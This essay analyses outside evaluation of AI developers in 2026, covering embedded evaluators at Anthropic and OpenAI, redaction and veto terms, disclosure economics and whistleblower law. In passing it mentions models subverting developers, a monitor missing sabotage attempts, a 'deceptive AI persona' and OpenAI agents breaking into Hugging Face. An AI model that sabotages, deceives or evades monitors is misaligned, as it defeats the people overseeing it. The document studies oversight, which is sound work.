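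OpenAI made two further agreements in November, with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed with OpenAI on a test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire agreement looks a lot like contract work, and it does seem closer to consultancy than to a check on OpenAI's claims.

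### The negotiations of autumn 2026

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. According to two people familiar with the private negotiations, both companies were meanwhile seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

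The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the embedded evaluators. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time. Either would make verification harder. Employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and because few organisations do this work, the ban would leave fewer people able to compare laboratories.

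The fear is reasonable. METR's security incidents in 2026 showed that attackers already see evaluators as targets, though the incidents apparently exposed nothing sensitive. The harder problem, which another person described to Reuters, is that the information a laboratory most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, details of a training method may be very valuable to a competitor and also explain why a model learned to deceive.

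According to two people cited in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

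Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with its own documents. The company had worked with METR for at least a year, yet a week after the Reuters report METR published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto. METR decided what to publish in that case only because Anthropic did not use its veto.

Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it allow evaluators to publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan does not name those laboratories or the evaluators, or give any conditions for publishing. The words "already using it" suggest a standard form that more than one laboratory has signed. OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo do not fit this description because both provide for redaction. Anthropic's new terms for METR fit it partly, because METR needs no approval to publish but must still remove information in the set categories.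 This evidence therefore does not show that either OpenAI or Anthropic has agreed to the term Reuters saw.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and described three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, Anthropic decides what the evaluator needs to answer a narrow question and must approve publication. At the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions in set categories. It can also say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. The third level adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator there so far, though Anthropic says it would like several. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic, unlike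 a bank, can choose its examiner and rewrite the terms of the visit.

### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that models do not show such behaviour in demanding tests, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess.

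OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from these reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". In the case of the faulty monitor, OpenAI could not object that the miss rate is embarrassing, but it could object that the logs reveal how the monitor works. That would probably be true, and the information could help somebody get past the monitor. Apollo would then publish its conclusion that the monitor misses sabotage, but not the logs that prove it.

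The word "simply" gives OpenAI considerable discretion. The ban applies only when OpenAI cuts a finding solely because it is unfavourable, and nearly all the evidence Apollo sees will also be confidential for some other reason. An outsider could not tell which reason led OpenAI to make a cut. The clause therefore protects the publication of Apollo's conclusions much better than the publication of its evidence, and the public gets delegated verification. Apollo can partly make up for this by explaining how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

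Apollo's summary of the terms does not specify who prevails if Apollo rejects a request. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the process includes no outside arbitrator.

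Most public criticism has been about access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot does not provide this. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

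Apollo complained too, while its pilot was still under way. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Those standards appear in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warned in September that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions.

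OpenAI says each evaluator receives what its assessment needs, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible. It calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access in early 2027. A short pilot is a sensible way to test whether the arrangements work and whether anything leaks.

Narrow access makes some of Apollo's four questions harder to answer than others. Apollo could learn a lot about whether one training run rewarded subversion by studying that run. But the claim that models have *not* attempted subversion during internal use covers everything they have done inside the company. One attempt would disprove it, but selected records can't come close to proving it. This is especially true if the records are mostly of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, since the attempts that matter most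 are those the monitors missed. According to EconoTimes, researchers at Nightingale likewise said that the limited access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots, but the agreed access may be too narrow to do either for this claim.

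### Do evaluators censor themselves?

A developer can decline to invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it, so an evaluator has a reason to be gentle even if the contract lets it publish everything. In its early account of its role, METR wrote that its future as an outside evaluator would depend partly on whether AI companies were keen to work with it and give it the necessary access. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

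*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes that disclosure and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the same rules applied to it. Anthropic could also revoke any authority METR has over it.

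These facts give METR a motive for restraint, but they are not evidence that it held anything back, and its published work suggests it did not. While Anthropic still had a veto, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they did not trust the methods in Anthropic's report to detect a high risk reliably. METR then contradicted Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for speeding up research. Apollo also complained about OpenAI, which is hard to explain if fear of losing access keeps evaluators quiet.

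Still, published criticism is a poor test for self-censorship, which happens before there is anything to redact. If an evaluator leaves the miss rate out of its draft because it expects the company to object, it can truthfully report that the company made no redactions. If it never asks for the monitoring logs, it has no refusal to report. Transluce has promised to publish its requests, but that won't reveal the ones it decides not to make. Publishing more of the evidence, as Cotra wants, would help readers spot a verdict softer than the evidence supports. But even METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra offers as a good example, left out the prompts and code, though it included an appendix on its methods.

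Embedding evaluators could make the problem better or worse. METR has more to lose now that six of its staff have desks at Anthropic than when it tested models for a few days at a time. But Amodei has publicly called embedded evaluators the key to verifying that companies keep their promises to slow down, so Anthropic would lose credibility if it removed METR after a harsh report. That deterrent depends on people noticing and caring, whereas a legal right of access would not. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

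## What readers can infer from a redacted report

When a developer uses its right to redact, readers see a conclusion without some of its evidence and have to guess whether that evidence would have changed their minds. They can guess better if the evaluator explains what kind of information was removed and how much the conclusion depended on it. Two METR reviews of Anthropic, published a year apart, differ greatly in how much the public could check.

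### METR's reviews of October 2025 and November 2026

The earlier review covered a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to bring about a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the redacted text and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged them by four criteria:

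- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the cuts weighed Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text bore on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic did well on all four. The cuts were fairly small and covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that the unmarked text was complete. METR agreed that the removed passages fit Anthropic's two stated reasons for redaction, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. It thought publishing them would have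 done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

Only two of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They removed an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this redacted information with METR. Careful readers could therefore identify the conclusions they had to take on trust, chiefly that the low risk of Opus 4 extended to Opus 4.1.

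The materiality criterion covered only METR's disagreements with Anthropic. If a redacted passage had persuaded METR to agree, the redaction would not have counted as material, even though readers would have lost the reason for the agreement. METR went beyond the criterion in its answer, as the two redacted passages it listed both supported its agreement. METR's October 2026 terms use a better criterion, which is whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information.

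Marked redactions also show only part of what readers are missing. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment relied on, and published the questions but could not publish the answers. It asked for more detail about a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of a model, and about whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Most of this material was never in Anthropic's report, so the redactions don't show that it is missing.

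The February 2026 report is a clearer case. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found no redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on, yet the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including its internal research tests. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on what the original report presented. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how much of a report a reader can check.

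METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Most of the team estimated that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them.

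Anthropic let METR publish the benchmark analysis behind this estimate, including scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that these scores make a lasting acceleration much more plausible, whereas someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. METR's main benchmark result was a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

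That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains, so it is narrower than the real uncertainty. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from changing its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR also had two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A reader could not tell from the published scores alone whether progress had barely sped up or become nearly three times as fast.

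METR's answer of about two therefore relied heavily on evidence that readers could not see. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz particularly regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, but readers cannot check how it reached that view.

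These cuts do much worse on the four criteria of 2025, because they covered most of METR's best evidence and were plainly material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling models safely, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa reports that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

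The 2026 redactions left readers much worse off than those in 2025, but they don't show that Anthropic had become more secretive. In 2025 METR was asking whether a model would sabotage its developer, and Anthropic could publish most of the evidence without teaching a competitor much. In 2026 METR was asking how fast Anthropic's research was going and why, and the best evidence would also have shown competitors how to do AI research faster. Anthropic therefore probably had a stronger reason to redact in 2026.

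### The August statement, in public and in private

In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two but considered a higher true figure plausible. The public statement omitted that uncertainty. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

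The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate. But it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, and it did not disclose that the company thought the speedup might already exceed two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed the statement to the public, reporting that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks but did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out the doubt. Competitors already knew from the public version that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a lot, and adding "possibly more than two" would not have revealed how.

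Anthropic was more forthcoming in early November, when it wrote in its registration statement for selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires that progress be running, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's central estimates seem to satisfy both conditions. One weakness in Cotra's inference is the baseline. Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger, and a comparison with its fastest earlier period could give a figure below two.

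Cotra then estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Better models come from more training compute and better methods, and METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. Methods must therefore have improved more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour is speeding up, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on about ten times, but warned that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

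This is close to the twelvefold figure from the informal staff polls, though those polls are weak evidence. Tadepalli attributed a smaller share directly to AI by allowing for growth in experimental computing power as well. Both are competent readers of the same public document, and the withheld estimates of algorithmic progress might help to decide between their conclusions.

### The economics of silence

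The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that buyers can assume the worst of a company that stays silent about its product's quality, provided that every company knows the quality of its own product and can prove it at no cost. If all the companies stayed silent, buyers would assume that every product was average, so companies with above-average products would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then think less of the companies that were still silent, and the better ones among those would disclose too. This continues until every company has disclosed except perhaps the very worst, which has nothing to gain.

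Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost of disclosure, such as the profit a company loses when competitors learn from what it publishes. With this cost, some companies stay silent even though their news is not the worst possible.

A simple case shows how this works. Let *q* be the quality of a developer's safeguards, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Disclosure costs *c*, measured in the same units. A developer that discloses ends up with *q* − *c*, and one that stays silent gets whatever readers believe the average silent developer to be worth. If every developer below some threshold *t* is silent, that average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so:

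*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and therefore *t* = 2*c*.

If *c* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so the lowest fifth of developers stay silent and readers rate each of them at 0.1. A developer with a quality of 0.15 stays silent, even though its safeguards are better than readers assume, because disclosing would leave it with 0.05. A developer with a quality of 0.3 discloses because it still ends up with 0.2. If developers lose nothing by disclosing, *c* is zero and the threshold falls to zero, as Grossman and Milgrom showed. If *c* is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, and readers learn nothing from silence.

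In the middle case, readers still think less of a silent developer, rating it 0.1 when the average for all developers is 0.5. But they don't assume the worst, and the developer may have an honest reason for its silence.

The result depends on several assumptions. Each developer knows its own quality, cannot lie about it, and must reveal either everything or nothing. Readers know that the developer has this information, how quality varies between developers, and what disclosure costs, and they draw the right conclusions. The developer cares only about readers' opinion of its quality and the cost of disclosing. Most of these assumptions fail in real cases. For example, a developer may not have run the test, and if readers cannot tell whether it has, a developer with a bad result can appear to have none.

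The assumption that readers know the cost of disclosure matters most for trade secrets. Suppose disclosure actually costs 0.1, but developers have convinced everybody that it costs 0.4. Readers then expect every developer below 0.8 to stay silent, so they rate silent developers at 0.4. At that rating, all developers below 0.5 prefer silence, and their true average is 0.25. Readers overrate them until somebody notices that developers between 0.5 and 0.8 are disclosing, which they would not do if the cost were 0.4. Overclaiming trade secrecy can therefore make silence look more innocent than it is, in addition to keeping a document private.

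In the acceleration case, people also disagree about which result would be bad. A reader worried about losing control of AI would count a high figure as bad news, while an investor might count it as good news. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR's findings came out shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale and less than two months after its chief executive had urged the industry to slow down. So it isn't clear which figure Anthropic would have wanted to hide, and investors and safety researchers who follow the rule about assuming the worst would reach opposite conclusions.

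A company probably also loses more by disclosing a larger figure, because evidence about a method that doubles the pace of research is worth more to a competitor than evidence about one that increases it by a tenth. If so, a heavy redaction is weak evidence that the company has found something powerful, even if it does not intend to mislead anyone.

The theory is more useful for interpreting the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2". A company with a speed-up of 1.2 would have had good reason to say "well below two", which is more reassuring and reveals very little. Anthropic chose the vaguer wording, which was a reason, even in August, to suspect that its figure was near 2.

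### A veto that nobody announces

Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but a publication veto can remove a whole review without a trace. This distorts the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 80 favourable and 20 unfavourable, and developers silently veto half of the unfavourable ones. Of the 90 reviews published, 89% are favourable, compared with 80% of all those completed. Readers could correct for the ten missing reviews if they knew about them, but they can't tell from the published ones that any are missing.

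An evaluator can disclose in each review that the company had a veto, as Jurkovic and colleagues did when Anthropic declined to use its veto over their work. The disclosure helps readers judge that review, but it doesn't help them count suppressed reviews, because it can appear only in published ones.

Suppose that developers must announce every veto. Readers see 80 favourable reviews, 10 unfavourable ones and 10 notices of a veto. Without knowing the reasons for the vetoes, they can work out that the true share of favourable reviews is between 80% and 90%. If they know that developers block only unfavourable reviews, they can work out that the share is exactly 80%, and they can read each notice as an unfavourable review without the details.

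The rule would also lead developers to veto only the most damaging reviews. Readers who see a notice will assume that the blocked review was about as bad as the average blocked review. A developer facing mild criticism would then do better to let it appear, which would lead readers to assume that the remaining blocked reviews were even worse. Grossman and Milgrom described the same process.

A veto is weaker evidence of an unfavourable review if developers also use vetoes to protect real trade secrets. If they block eight favourable reviews for that reason, ten of the 18 notices are for unfavourable reviews. A blocked review then has a 56% chance of being unfavourable, which is well above the 20% for reviews in general but far from certain. If developers block half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, a blocked review is no more likely to be unfavourable than any other.

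| Reviews vetoed | Reviews published | Favourable share of published reviews | Chance that a vetoed review is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 favourable, 20 unfavourable | 80% | – |
| 10 unfavourable | 80 favourable, 10 unfavourable | 89% | 100% |
| 10 unfavourable, 8 favourable | 72 favourable, 10 unfavourable | 88% | 56% |
| 10 unfavourable, 40 favourable | 40 favourable, 10 unfavourable | 80% | 20% |

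A notice that says only that a developer vetoed a review is hard to interpret unless readers know how often developers block favourable reviews to protect trade secrets, and developers have an incentive to say this happens often. The evaluator could resolve this by stating whether its verdict was favourable, which seldom requires revealing a secret. Readers also need to know how many reviews were started, because a developer that dislikes an early draft could end the project before there is a finished review to veto.

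### What a materiality statement adds

Under the newer agreements, an evaluator publishes its conclusion even if the evidence is redacted, so readers do not have to guess the verdict. They can then use the materiality statement to decide how much of the argument they can judge for themselves. METR's statement in the *Frontier Risk Report* was reassuring, so readers could judge most of that argument as printed. Given the statement in the November assessment of Anthropic, they have to treat much of the argument as expert testimony. Without these statements, readers could not tell from the redactions which approach to take.

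The statement also makes overclaiming riskier. A company that cuts the key evidence can expect the evaluator to say so publicly, as METR did, and others to ask about it afterwards.

But readers can easily misuse this information. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it was allowed to publish only some of its arguments and that its full case is stronger. That may be a good reason to put more trust in METR's estimate of about two than the benchmark analysis alone would justify. However, METR had already taken the redacted evidence into account, so readers who raise the estimate from two to three because so much is missing are counting that evidence twice.

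Readers cannot learn from a materiality statement what they would have concluded from the evidence themselves. This is a serious gap in the November assessment, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on questions where other experts might disagree, whereas if the redacted evidence were a single clear measurement, they would have to trust little more than METR's honesty.

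The reliability of the statement also depends on the evaluator's candour. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but outsiders cannot check whether they fully solved the problem.

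A statement about redactions also doesn't cover evidence that the evaluator never obtained. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact, and the public knows about it only because METR chose to mention it. Readers of a published review can also miss disagreements that the two sides resolved earlier. An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. METR published both sets of numbers.

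A second expert who read the same evidence could provide a check on METR's judgement that METR's own statements cannot. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has tried to see that evidence. White (2026), writing as Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 to give the committee the unredacted assessment or the missing information, because both were highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

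Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied to the refusal the same day, saying that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. That inference is too quick, since a company with good safety practices would also have reason to keep such details from its competitors. But Byrne is right that a reason not to publish evidence isn't necessarily a reason to refuse to show it in confidence. Anthropic could still object that a committee might leak the data or that its members lack the expertise to interpret it, but White made neither argument in the letter.

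## Employees and uninvited researchers

Employees and uninvited researchers can both check a developer's claims without an evaluation contract. Employees already see much of the evidence, but they have promised to keep it confidential. Uninvited researchers have made no such promise, but they see only what any customer sees, and the developer can end that access by closing their accounts.

### What employees sign

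An employee's NDA usually covers everything the company has not published, and it still binds employees after they leave. In the earlier example of a monitor that misses one in five of a model's sabotage attempts, the engineer who measured that rate can't share it with a reporter or a friend at another laboratory.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if the criticism is true and based on public information. A former engineer who had signed one could not write that a published safety report is unconvincing, though an NDA alone would allow it.

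Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and so risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed, so outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

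In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers offered few details. This is a fair reason not to treat the letter as evidence of any particular danger, but it doesn't count against the signers, because people bound by NDAs would be vague whether or not they knew something alarming.

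### Whom an employee may tell

Federal law gives employees a narrow exception to trade secret law. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), whose opening appears in Lexaris' *18 USC 1833*, a person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. According to the official text on GovInfo, contractors and consultants count as employees for this purpose, and employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from an employee who did not receive this notice.

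The engineer in the example could therefore disclose the miss rate to a state attorney general, if the engineer suspected that the company had broken a law. Disclosure to a newspaper would not qualify, because a reporter is neither an official nor an attorney and publication is not confidential. Disclosure to a private evaluator such as METR would not qualify either. The statute allows "indirect" disclosure to an official, so METR could arguably pass along a sealed envelope as a messenger, but it could not use the contents in a report.

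Even an engineer who tells the right person has limited protection. The immunity provision covers liability under trade secret law but does not mention claims for breach of an NDA, although a court might refuse to enforce a contract that stops somebody from reporting a crime. It also does not stop the company from firing the engineer, so protection against dismissal has to come from whistleblower laws.

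| Law | Who can rely on it | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (trade secret liability only) | Any individual, including contractors | A suspected violation of law | A government official or attorney, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected violation of law | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate |
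| California Labor Code 1107.1, added by SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| EU Directive 2019/1937, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection | A breach of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, on conditions, the public |
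| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US federal bill) | Employees and contractors | AI security lapses, violations of law and serious dangers | The employer, regulators or Congress |

SB 53, a California law of September 2025, requires large developers to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risk. Its main change for employees is that some of them may now report a danger that breaks no law. Under the new section of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a developer may not block such a report by contract or punish the employee who makes it. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial.

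The danger must also meet the definition on Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which requires a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees may stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk meets the threshold. It also says that it is unclear who counts as a "covered" employee, which could mean anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team.

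The engineer with the faulty monitor would probably do better to report a violation. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company had publicly claimed that its monitor catches nearly all sabotage, the engineer could tell the Attorney General that the claim was false without having to estimate how many people might die. According to LawAI, this is the first time employees have been able to correct what companies publish about their safety frameworks. The public may never hear the correction, because the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

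SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that the protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can award damages, which matters because the $10,000 civil penalty is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

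Employees outside the covered group can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but that law (text on FindLaw) does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. In an archived guide, *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, a California regulator warned informants that state law does not protect private employees' disclosures that reveal a trade secret. A recruiter who sent the Attorney General a document containing a trade secret might therefore be immune under federal law from a trade secret lawsuit and still lose the job. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exemption, so a covered employee should be safer, though a court could disagree.

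Contractors get less protection than employees. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists their removal from the whistleblower provisions among the amendments to SB 53. LawAI points out that developers often use contractors to attack and evaluate their models, so the amendment excludes people who are likely to find problems.

European law protects more people and permits disclosure to more recipients. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, as well as relatives who might face retaliation at work for someone else's report. A person may go public if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they have reason to believe that the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest. A report that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it reveals a trade secret. But the person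 must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it concerned a breach, so a danger that the AI Act permits would not qualify.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors and reports of serious dangers that break no law. This protection was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand whistleblower protection.

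### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Wang had co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

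OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

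Korbak says that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

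Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving monitorability, the ability to catch a model's misbehaviour, chiefly by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could open because she had helped with recruiting. She says she had asked for the access to be removed, that she opened a sensitive message by accident, and that she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which had reported concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

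The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something that a policy forbade, especially if the policy was new. Employers have legal reasons not to publish accusations against former staff, but OpenAI's statement is too general to check. The researchers, for their part, have an interest in their own version. No court appears to have examined either account.

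The American statutes would not have protected a disclosure to METR, however alarming its contents, because METR is not a government official, an attorney, a supervisor or a colleague. The federal immunity would have been irrelevant in any case, because OpenAI fired the researchers and is not known to have sued them. The EU directive would not have helped much either, even for staff in Europe. A private evaluator is neither the company nor a public authority, and a confidential conversation with one is probably not a public disclosure.

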